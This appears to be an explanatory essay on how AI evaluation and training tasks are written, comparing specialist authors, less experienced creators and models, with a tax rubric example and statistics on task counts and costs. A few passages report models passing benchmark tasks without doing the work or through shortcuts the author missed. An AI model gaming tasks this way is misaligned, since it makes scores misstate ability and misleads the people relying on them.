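# Scaling expert task creation for AI evaluation: specialists, less experienced creators and models as authors

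## What an evaluation task contains and what its author has to know

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a piece of work, applies a scoring rule to the result, and treats the score as evidence about what the system can do. Developers use evaluations to compare a new model with the last one, and companies use them to decide whether to trust a model with a job. Most evaluations consist of a few dozen to several thousand separate tasks, and someone has to write each one. Since models began doing professional work such as tax returns and legal memos, people who can write good tasks have become scarce and expensive. Evaluators disagree about who should write them, and the answer depends on what a task contains and what its author needs to know.

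AI developers also train models on tasks built the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to higher scores. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers and found that laboratories use the same products for training and testing. One supplier's employee estimated that demand for training is ten to twenty times demand for benchmarks, so the training market is the source of much of the knowledge about making tasks in quantity.

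### The parts of a task

A task has a prompt, the files or software that the work requires, and a grader that scores the result. Most authors also write a reference answer. *Specification*, by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, includes a checklist of what authors should decide in writing before they build anything: what the task should test, what resources the model can use, what information the prompt will include, which steps are hard, how long a person would need, and how to score the result.

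A task's author decides what the prompt asks for and what it leaves unsaid. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience reviewing for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, advises authors to state the goal briefly and let the model work out how to reach it. A common fault at Terminal Bench is to start from a prompt that a model can handle and delete words until it fails. The model then has to guess what is wanted, so its score is a poor measure of ability. Wording alone can change scores a good deal. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, cut a set of prompts to 42% of their original length on average by leaving out hints about where to find data and how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

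For the files, the author has to decide which documents to include, how untidy to leave them, and whether two of them should conflict. Some tasks also need an environment, such as a copy of a booking website or a spreadsheet program, which determines what actions the model can take and what those actions do. The environment has to contain everything an honest solution requires and nothing that gives the answer away. Authors often get this wrong. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes an audit of five public terminal benchmarks, which found that a model could pass over 15% of the tasks without doing the work.

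A reference answer is a known result that passes the grader. It proves that the task has a solution and that the grader accepts it, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends one for every task. But it can also hide a flaw in the task. For example, an author who has planted a fault in a computer system knows where it is, and may write down the repair without diagnosing the fault as the model would have to. Bercovich treats a reference solution that goes straight to the answer as a warning that the author relied on facts missing from the prompt.

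The grader may be a program, a person, or a model with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Programs are cheap and consistent but reject good answers in an unexpected form. Models handle free text better but need checking against human judgement, and human specialists are slow and expensive. Deciding what to check is harder than choosing the grader. Anthropic suggests that two specialists working separately should reach the same verdict on an answer, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. When the task is to advise a client, these two requirements can conflict.

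### A home sale

The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), released in October, contains 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files. Tax professionals wrote the records, expected outcomes and grading criteria. Surge sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that specialists' tasks reveal problems that other tasks don't. However, the rule behind the edition's opening example is public, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

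The client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. On either date, she qualifies to exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax. OpenAI's Astra model reached that conclusion in all five attempts, but its answers went no further. Anthropic's Opus added, in all five of its own, that the exclusion has an end date and that she could lose it by waiting too long.

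The end date follows from the residence test in the IRS's *Publication 523*, the US tax authority's guide to selling a home. A seller must have owned the home, and lived in it, for at least 24 months of the five years before the sale. Anna still owns the condo, so the ownership half takes care of itself. Residence is different, because the five-year window moves forward with the date of sale while her departure stays fixed. Suppose that she had lived there without a break for several years and left at the end of August 2024. For a sale in mid-October 2026 the window opens in mid-October 2021 and contains about 34 months of residence. For mid-January 2027 it contains about 31. Each further month of delay removes one more. Write *M* for the date she moved out and *S* for the date of sale:

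residence in the window = *M* − (*S* − 5 years)

This must be at least two years, so *S* can be no later than *M* + 3 years, the end of August 2027. After that she loses the full exclusion, though the tax code allows a partial one in some circumstances.

Whether this matters to Anna depends on how late her sale might close. In the September survey for NAR's *Realtors Confidence Index* (2026), members of the National Association of Realtors, the American estate agents' trade body, reported that 16% of contracts had settled late and 7% had collapsed in the previous three months. Contracts typically closed in 30 days, so an ordinary delay would not push a January closing past August. A collapsed contract followed by a slow spring might, as might a decision to let the condo for a year and wait for a better price. A client who has heard only that both dates are fine has no reason to avoid that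 decision.

An author who knows the residence test thoroughly but has never seen a sale fall through would think Anna's question is about two dates. This author would probably write the same prompt, and the rubric might look like the first five rows below. The rubric is invented for illustration, and every line of it is correct.

| Criterion | Answer without the deadline | Answer with the deadline |
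|---|---|---|
| States the test of two years' residence in the last five | Met | Met |
| Finds that October 2026 qualifies | Met | Met |
| Finds that January 2027 qualifies | Met | Met |
| Gives the $250,000 limit | Met | Met |
| Explains which tax year each closing date falls in | Met | Met |
| **Score on these five** | **5 of 5** | **5 of 5** |
| Warns that eligibility ends around late August 2027 | Missed | Met |
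| **Score on all six** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

The five-line version tests whether a model can apply a rule to dates the client supplies, but not whether it notices a date she left out. This is an example of *flattening*, used here to mean that a task or rubric gives the same score to work that a specialist would rank differently. Proofreading will not reveal it, because none of the five lines contains an error. Rubrics that models write unaided can have the same defect. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), answers to writing tasks averaged 98.3% on such rubrics, which failed to identify the weak answers.

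After adding the sixth line, the author also has to decide how much it counts. Surge AI passes an attempt that meets at least 95% of the criteria. If six criteria count equally, an answer that omits only the deadline scores 83% and fails, but with twenty it scores 95% and passes. Comparisons between whole answers have a similar problem, because a plain count of wins and losses treats every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues asked specialists to rate how bad GPT-5's answers were when graders had preferred the human's work. The specialists rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, but the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

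*Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the evaluation claims to measure, so whether the five-line task is a bad one depends on that claim. The short rubric is fine for testing how well someone applies the residence rule, but for testing how well they advise a home seller, it leaves out part of the job. Psychologists call this a failure of content validity, which requires the content to cover every important aspect of the thing measured. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

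One could fairly object that the sixth line penalises a model for omitting a deadline Anna never asked about, which looks like the hidden requirement that Anthropic warns against. The defence is that this benchmark is meant to test whether models raise problems the user hasn't mentioned, and that a competent adviser would see this one without prompting. Bercovich's rule for such disputes at Terminal Bench is that an author who calls something standard in the field has to cite an authority for it. The IRS guide is an authority for the date, but the task relies on the judgement of professional advisers to decide whether an adviser who omits it has done the job badly.

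### Three kinds of knowledge

To write the six-line version, an author has to know the field, which here means the residence test and how to apply it. They also need to know the downstream failure modes, which are the ways work that looks acceptable on delivery causes harm or expense later. Finally, they need to know what the evaluation's scores are for and what current models can already do. An author who had watched Astra and Opus both get the two dates right, for example, would know that the dates no longer distinguish the two models.

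People have these in different combinations. An estate agent who sees contracts collapse every month may never have heard of the residence test. A lecturer in tax law may know the test precisely but never have had a client whose buyer withdrew. Either of them may be unfamiliar with AI models.

Long experience in a field does not bring skill at writing tests. The professionals who wrote tasks for Patwardhan and colleagues averaged 14 years in their occupations but still had to complete a training course and pass a quiz before taking part. According to Bercovich, this is because an author must anticipate every legitimate way to reach the answer and every way to cheat, which most specialists have no reason to do in their own work.

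Medical schools have relied on their teachers for exam questions for decades, and they have better measurements of the gap. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* (Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu, 2019) describes an analysis of 555 questions from three schools, in which raters gave higher marks to questions by authors with formal training in question writing than to those by untrained colleagues. The raters had come through the same training programme and may have favoured its style. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, only 28.8% of 1,925 exam questions by 50 faculty members were free of writing flaws. The longest option was the correct one in about a fifth of the multiple-choice questions, which lets a student score without knowing the subject, much as a leaky environment does for a model. Some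 of this skill can be taught. In *The impact of repeated item development training*, medical teachers became better at predicting how hard their questions would be after a second round of workshops.

Other task creators know models well but hardly know the field. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of an AI coding tool can be better than an AI researcher at finding the limit of what models can do. But such a person is easy to fool about substance. Bercovich found at Terminal Bench that highly technical-sounding work could persuade a reviewer from outside the field that a task was good. Knowledge of models also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of tax. Bercovich wrote in April 2026 that many tasks that had seemed reasonable for the benchmark's previous version would already be too easy. Intuition is a poor substitute for current knowledge of models, because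 a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds and then stall on an interactive menu that a person would find simple.

Task creators therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from novice to expert. From here on, a *high-context specialist* is someone who has all three kinds of knowledge, and a *less experienced creator* is someone who lacks at least one, however able otherwise. By this definition, a tax partner with twenty years of practice who has never watched a model attempt a tax return is a less experienced creator.

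Gaps in an author's knowledge show up partly in the *yield*, the share of submitted tasks that survive review. For *AcademiClaw* (2026), undergraduates contributed problems from their own studies that AI agents had failed to solve. Specialists reviewed the 230 candidates, and 80 entered the benchmark, a yield of 35%. A low yield raises the cost of each usable task because reviewers also spend time on the rejected ones. Yield is only as good a measure of quality as the review it depends on. A reviewer who checked only whether each line of the five-line home-sale rubric was accurate would have approved it.

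Evaluators who need more tasks than a handful of specialists can write have three options. They can still have high-context specialists write the tasks and accept fewer tasks, so that the person deciding what to ask and score knows how the work goes wrong. They can bring in less experienced creators and rely on training and review to supply what those creators lack. Or they can have AI models draft the tasks and have specialists spend their time correcting the drafts.

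## The case for having specialists write the tasks themselves

The two main reasons to have high-context specialists write every task are that they can't fully explain to other authors what makes a task good, and that a cheap task can waste far more money than it saves.

### What specialists leave out when they explain their work

An adviser who has seen a client lose the home-sale exclusion will think of the deadline as soon as Anna talks about waiting. If an evaluator asks this adviser to write guidelines so that other people can produce a hundred tax tasks, the adviser will probably explain the residence test and the $250,000 limit. But the adviser may not mention asking how late a sale could slip, because they do that without thinking of it as a step. Psychologists call this tacit knowledge, which people use but can't readily put into words.

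Cognitive task analysis, a method of structured interviewing, gives some idea of how much specialists leave out when they explain their work. The interviewer takes a specialist through a job step by step, asking what they do, how they do it and how they choose between alternatives. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) applied the method to cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching the operation at the University of Southern California, then interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three other surgeons, drew up a reference list of 46 steps, and checked the filmed lessons against it.

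| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted in teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Altogether the surgeons left out about 60% of the list. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the 27 actions. In the interviews they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting and 31 after it, so even with prompting they left out about a third of the list on average.

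The study covers three surgeons and one operation, and the 73% is a rough figure because the list has only five decisions. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual explanation, which is that years of practice make a skill automatic and people lose conscious access to what they do automatically. But Campbell and colleagues also note that even expert surgeons seldom perform this operation, so practice may not be the whole explanation. Teachers may also skip what they expect their students to know.

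The same paper has good evidence against the argument. Campbell and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons, merged their answers into one account, had the surgeons correct it, and built a lesson and a checklist from the result. They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to this lesson or the usual one. Surgeons who didn't know which lesson each trainee had taken watched them perform the operation on a model. Trainees who had taken the new lesson scored 17.75 out of 19 on average, against 15.14 for the others. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the new lesson, which favoured that lesson, and the two groups did about equally well on written questions. Still, the result suggests that specialists can pass on a good deal of what they know if someone helps them put it into words.

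That help is slow and expensive. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, which comes from a European and an American society of surgeons, recommends asking specialists about errors they have made or seen and about common reasons for having to intervene again, both of which are downstream failure modes. The interviews typically involve more than 15 specialists and take three to six months. An evaluator who wanted guidelines this thorough for tax would have to repeat the interviews for home sales, partnerships, estates and so on, and revise the guidelines whenever the rules changed. A specialist who writes a task directly only has to identify what matters in one client's case.

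If surgeons leave out most of the decisions when they teach, a tax adviser may do the same when writing a rubric. But people can often recognise a fault that they would not have thought to list. Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, discusses this problem in training AI agents, where someone can judge an agent's work afterwards but could not have written a complete scoring rule beforehand. An adviser who reads Astra's answer to Anna might notice the missing deadline even if they hadn't thought of it while drafting the rubric. Old case files help in a similar way, because they record what went wrong. The argument is therefore strong for specialists who start from real cases and read models' answers before they finish the rubric, but much weaker for those who write from memory.

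### What a cheap task wastes

The financial argument comes from Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning tasks for AI laboratories. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that laboratories would soon spend so much running each training task that economising on writing it would make no sense.

Their calculation starts from the price of Grok 4, a leading model in August 2025, which was $15 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) A laboratory that uses its computers for training gives up the chance to sell that output, so Erdil and colleagues treated the price as the cost of the computing. In their experience, an attempt at a frontier training task already ran to about 100,000 tokens. They expected 500,000 within a year, because Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing about fivefold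 annually. They took the figure of 64 attempts per task from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and assumed that a laboratory would use each task five times:

one attempt = 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50

one training run = 64 attempts × $7.50 = $480

five training runs = 5 × $480 = $2,400

At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the same calculation gives $480 for five runs. This fits their view that paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient in August 2025.

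The conclusion about who should write tasks also depends on the claim that tasks and computing are complements, meaning that each is worth less without enough of the other. A laboratory about to spend $2,400 running a task saves little by buying it for $100, and wastes most of the $2,400 if the model learns nothing from the task. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected laboratories to move from automatically generated tasks and large numbers of low-paid contractors to full-time specialists, who would spend months building up context and write each task individually.

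Complementarity alone does not justify a price near $2,400. If the value of a training run with a fixed number of tasks is proportional to *d*^*a* × *c*^*b*, where *d* is the amount spent on writing each task and *c* the amount spent on running it, then value for a given budget is highest when *d*/*c* = *a*/*b*. For a task that costs $2,400 to run, the laboratory should pay $2,400 if writing and computing matter equally (*a* = *b*), but only $240 if *a* is a tenth of *b*. In both cases, spending on tasks rises in proportion to spending on computing, as Erdil and colleagues predicted, but they had no measurement of how much training improves when more is spent on writing each task.

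Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in the discussion under *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, agreed with the direction of the forecast but thought it might overstate average spending by a factor of ten or more. Laboratories train on many short tasks as well as long ones. The markup in the prices they charge customers could easily make computing look three times as expensive as it is. Laboratories can also buy more computers much faster than they can find people to write good tasks, so Greenblatt expected them to spend about a tenth as much on tasks as on computing. Greenblatt found the Mechanize figure more plausible for some high-quality environments than for a typical one.

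The forecast was for August 2026, and by then the top models cost more per token than Grok 4 had. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists $30 per million output tokens for its flagship in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $50 in September. At $50, with everything else unchanged, the calculation gives $8,000 per task. If the true cost of computing is a third of that, it is about $2,700, and a laboratory that spends a tenth as much on writing as on computing would pay about $270 for the writing. The method can therefore produce estimates from a few hundred dollars to several thousand. The price of a top model is also a poor guide to later costs because, as Epoch AI points out, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

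Reports of what laboratories spend don't settle the matter. Barber and Denain cite a story in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025. We can't work out the price per environment from that total, since by Greenblatt's arithmetic $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, reports that laboratories often pay about $20,000 for a replica of a website and reuse it for later models. That supports the assumption about reuse, though a laboratory can set many tasks on one website.

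The prediction about who would write the tasks looks more doubtful. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a more recent overview, a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks are enough to measure a model but far too few to train one, and nobody can label thousands more by hand in every field. The most likely outcome is that laboratories pay specialists for some expensive tasks and get most of the rest more cheaply.

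Mechanize would also gain if laboratories paid more for tasks, since it sells them. Its article ends with an advertisement for software engineers, which makes sense for coding tasks because the engineers who build the environment also know the field it tests. A company that wanted tasks in tax or nursing would need to hire people who know those fields as well as people who can build software.

### When a wrong score misleads a decision

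Mechanize's calculation mostly doesn't apply to evaluation. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each GDPval task. At $7.50 an attempt, that would cost $22.50 per model for each task, so an evaluator has almost no reason to pay thousands of dollars for a task based on computing costs alone. The case for paying that much has to rest on the consequences of someone believing a wrong score.

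Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a model advise clients without human review, and the wrong choice would cost it $10 million. It plans to test the model on 100 tasks, and having specialists write them would cost an extra $2,000 per task, or $200,000 in all. The extra spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong choice by more than two percentage points. A company that only wants help with its internal newsletter would lose much less from a wrong choice and could reasonably use cheaper tasks.

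A bad task can also do more damage in an evaluation than in training. A training run with thousands of tasks can include some useless ones without much harm. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation, so one bad task affects a fifth of an occupation's score. Adding tasks would help if authors made unrelated mistakes, because errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but it would not correct an omission that all the authors share. If no one writing tax tasks thinks about deadlines, a thousand tasks will overstate the models' ability as much as fifty would, though the result will look more precise.

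Most evaluations are also small, which makes specialists easier to afford. A team of specialists might write a few hundred tasks in several months, but a laboratory that needs tens of thousands for training could not find enough specialists. This advantage shrinks if models improve so fast that the evaluator has to replace the tasks every year.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is one of the largest evaluations written by specialists. Patwardhan and colleagues required applicants to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. Applicants also had to pass a video interview and a background check before the training and quiz. The team accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each of the 44 occupations has 30 tasks and had at least five qualified professionals, so each person wrote six tasks or fewer on average. OpenAI therefore spread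 the work across many specialists, whereas Erdil and colleagues had full-time staff in mind.

Contributors based their tasks on work they had produced in their jobs, or close imitations of it, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, the contributor supplied a request, any reference files, and a finished piece of work to compare with the models' output. Half of the tasks would take a professional four hours or more, and the longest 605 hours.

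AI models reviewed each task first and flagged problems such as missing files or a task that looked as if it would take only five minutes. Contributors could ignore these suggestions. Although the project was committed to specialists, a generalist from outside the field then checked that the task followed the project's rules. Next, someone from the same occupation judged whether it was representative of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the information provided. A third reviewer worked with the contributor until the task was good enough. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five. At the start, OpenAI's researchers read every task themselves, and they trained contributors who consistently wrote good tasks to be reviewers.

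For the main results, specialists graded the work by comparing a model's version with the contributor's, without being told which was which. This partly solves the problem of tacit knowledge, because graders can prefer one answer for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. It also takes a lot of specialist time, since each comparison took over an hour and a new model needs new comparisons. Agreement between graders averaged 71%. An automated grader agreed with the specialists 66% of the time, but OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes it as too unreliable to replace them.

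Models have improved quickly on these tasks. When OpenAI published GDPval in autumn 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports scores on the same measure of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI has since moved away from that comparison. In July, it reported a rating for GPT-5.6 from a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra in September don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with each other and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856.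 The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the three are practically tied. These ratings show which models do better on the specialists' tasks, but not how any of them compares with a specialist.

The April scores do not show that models can do 85% of what these professionals do, because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people or proprietary software. They also put the full context in the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that in practice a lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. The contributors knew about this side of the work, but the format gave them little room to test it.

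The grading may also have overrated some models. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, pointed out that neat formatting and strong visuals could earn an answer points even if its content was no better. This matters because PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files make up over 80% of the work required in GDPval. Specialist graders are well placed to see past presentation, but it can still influence them.

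On Surge AI's tax tasks, which also came from professionals, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, compared with 84.9% on GDPval. Spotting what a client has overlooked, as in Anna's case, is closer to what specialists say they can add. But a model succeeds on GDPval by matching one professional's work, while Surge requires it to meet 95% of a list of criteria, which a competent accountant might also fail to do. The gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence about which set of tasks is better. Before paying specialists to write every task, an evaluator would need to see different kinds of authors compared on the same assignment, and neither benchmark does this.

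## The case for a wider pool of less experienced creators

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared experts and non-experts at labelling, which means reading a piece of text and answering a fixed question about it. This is a smaller job than writing a task. The researchers paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label text that experts had already labelled, and collected ten answers for each item.

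In one of their five experiments, workers rated how strongly 100 headlines expressed anger, fear and other emotions. A single worker's ratings agreed with the experts less well than another expert's did, but the average of four workers' ratings agreed about as well as one expert's (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.58). Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, but even ten were not enough on fear. The 7,000 ratings cost $2. In another experiment, workers chose which of three meanings "president" had in each of 177 passages. Their majority answer differed from the expert label in one passage, where the expert label was wrong because it classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

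If task writing worked like labelling, a group of people who each know less than a specialist could do as well as one for much less money. But labelling is easier to delegate, because the researchers have already made the hard decisions. Snow and colleagues chose the text, wrote the questions and limited the answers to a number or a short list. For an experiment on the order of events, they cut the experts' fourteen possible relations to two, "before" and "after". *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019) simplified the work in a similar way. Workers had to find the summary in programmers' notes about their code, and they could do this without knowing any programming, by filtering out text that was obviously about something else.

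Some judgements are hard to simplify. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) first used Mechanical Turk workers with excellent approval records to rate explanations. The workers' agreement was 0.139, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Graduate students reached 0.721 after training and a qualifying test.

An evaluator can average ten labels for one headline because they all answer the same question, but can't average ten different tasks. Even if ten people wrote rubrics for the same task, Anna's home sale, a majority vote could make the combined rubric worse by removing the August 2027 deadline if only two of them had thought of it.

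It would be better to keep every criterion that anyone proposes and have a specialist remove the bad ones. If each author independently has a 20% chance of thinking of the deadline, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is a good argument for a wide pool, but only if someone in the pool has the relevant knowledge. Ten authors who have never seen a sale fall through are all likely to overlook the deadline.

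### What more tasks buy

The simplest argument for volume is statistical. Suppose that a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and that the tasks are an independent random sample of the work the evaluation is about. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.2 with 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 36% to 64% with 50 tasks and from 46% to 54% with 500. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks, which is a lot for a small team of specialists to write.

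An evaluator with few tasks can have the model attempt each one repeatedly, but this reduces only the random error from individual attempts. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends repeating attempts until that error is small compared with the differences between tasks. After that, more attempts add very little.

Small sets do better at comparing two models. Suppose a new model passes 60% of 50 tasks and an old one passes 50%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the ten-point difference is 9.9 points. Abbas and colleagues advise comparing the models task by task instead, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. If the new model alone passes 15% of the tasks and the old one alone passes 5%, the standard error falls to 6.2 points. Treating the scores as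 independent would require about two and a half times as many tasks to reach the same precision. Even so, a ten-point lead could still be luck. With 500 tasks, the task-by-task standard error would be 1.9 points and the lead would be clear.

METR's measurements show a similar gain in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

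Added tasks help only if they are difficult enough. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of METR's 82 shortest tasks, so those tasks revealed almost nothing about its limits. The critique called for many more tasks of 16 hours to five days. A METR employee agreed that the shortage was a real problem but said that long tasks are hard to make, and not only because they are expensive. One suite that METR built with Epoch AI seemed partly saturated before it was finished, meaning that models could already do much of it. Less experienced creators can probably supply short tasks most easily, but strong models already pass most of those.

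Evaluators also need many tasks to measure high reliability. A company that wants a model to advise clients unsupervised may care whether it succeeds 99% of the time, and a few dozen tasks aren't enough to establish that. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because failures on broken tasks would make a capable model look less reliable than it is. A handful of specialists would struggle to write that many tasks, but relying on a large pool of beginners would make it hard to keep the error rate that low.

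### Variety and the expert blind spot

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks by one author tend to resemble each other. A tax adviser may keep returning to the same sort of client and the same traps. Survey researchers have this problem when they interview several people from one household, and their correction works here too. If each author writes *m* tasks, and results on two tasks by the same author have a correlation of *r*, then

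effective number of tasks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between tasks by the same author is only 0.05, 500 tasks written by five authors (100 each) provide about as much information as 84 independent tasks, compared with about 417 if 100 authors write five each. The 0.05 figure is invented, but evaluators do have to allow for correlated tasks. Kwa and colleagues, for example, gave less weight to each task in a large family of related tasks.

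Snow and colleagues found a hint that variety can matter more than individual skill. They trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines, using either one expert's labels or labels from several workers, with one label per headline. The program did better with the workers' labels on five of seven measures. They suggested this may be because every labeller, including experts, has a strong personal bias, and using several workers mixes those biases.

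Specialists may also misjudge what other people find difficult. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems, some written as equations and others in words, by how hard students would find them. Students who had taken a year of algebra solved more than half of the word problems but fewer than 30% of the equations. The high school teachers had expected the word problems to be harder, because students would first have to translate them into equations. The middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, ranked the problems fairly accurately. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' results, compared with zero for the high school teachers' ranking.

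Those correlations come from only six kinds of problem, and the two groups of teachers differed in more than their knowledge of mathematics. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* gives some further support. Among 48 trainee teachers, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students had to master equations before they could solve word problems. This was true whatever their course and whatever they planned to teach.

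People who ask AI models for help are often beginners in the field they ask about. A tax adviser writing a prompt about a home sale will probably include the date the seller moved out, because the adviser knows it matters. A real client might leave it out and describe the new kitchen at length. Someone who has sold one home and found the tax rules confusing could write a more realistic prompt than the adviser. The evaluation would then test whether a model asks for the missing date.

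However, the middle school teachers taught children for a living, so they were not beginners, even though they had less mathematical training. The research supports using authors who know something that specialists overlook, which is a weaker claim than that less experienced authors are better. The research also concerns what students find hard. Models may find different things hard, which an evaluator can check by running the task on current models.

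### When all the authors miss the same thing

The standard error leaves out mistakes that all the authors share. If their shared omissions raise the score by a fixed number of points, the typical total error is

total error = √(bias² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The table gives the result in percentage points for a pass rate of about 50%.

| Number of tasks | No shared bias | Bias of 5 points | Bias of 10 points |
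|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

A set of 500 tasks from a wider pool is better than 50 unbiased tasks from specialists if the larger set's bias is below about 6.7 points. If that bias is 10 points, the 50 tasks are better than any number from the pool. In practice, specialists have biases too, and an evaluator can't estimate the size of either group's bias from the scores alone.

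A shared bias does less harm when it affects every model equally. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend over time than in any one model's time horizon, because all the models faced the same tasks and an unusually easy set would make them all look better than they are. This doesn't help with Anna's question, because a rubric that omits the deadline hides the difference between Opus and Astra.

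Some biases come from the organisation that commissions the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR on how its tasks differ from ordinary work: software scores all of them automatically, none involves dealing with other AI agents, and very few penalise a single mistake. Adding more authors, specialist or not, would produce more tasks with these features if they worked to the same specification.

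Adding tasks can also change what an evaluation measures. After METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks, its estimate of how quickly time horizons had doubled since 2023 went from every 165 days to every 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Such shifts are likely to be a bigger problem for an evaluator who accepts whatever a large pool submits, since the contributors' interests will decide much of the mix of tasks.

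### METR's task bounty

METR tried to get variety by paying the public for tasks. Its original call, *Bounty*, asked for tasks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally more than 20 in some cases. METR wanted AI agents to get stuck for different reasons on different tasks, because otherwise a small improvement in something like web browsing might produce a sudden jump in scores.

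METR offered contributors $20 for an idea, paid as a 10% chance of $200, and $200 for a detailed specification. For a working task, it offered three times the cost of having a person do the work, plus a bonus for qualities such as originality. A task that would take a $100-an-hour engineer ten hours was worth $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus. METR later advertised a simpler rate of $300 for each hour a professional would need, and reported that it had paid out over $100,000. At that rate, $100,000 buys about 33 tasks that would each take a professional ten hours.

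METR called quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submitted tasks. An agent might fail because of a bug in the grader or a missing file, or succeed through a shortcut the author hadn't noticed, so METR required someone other than the author to attempt each task before submission.

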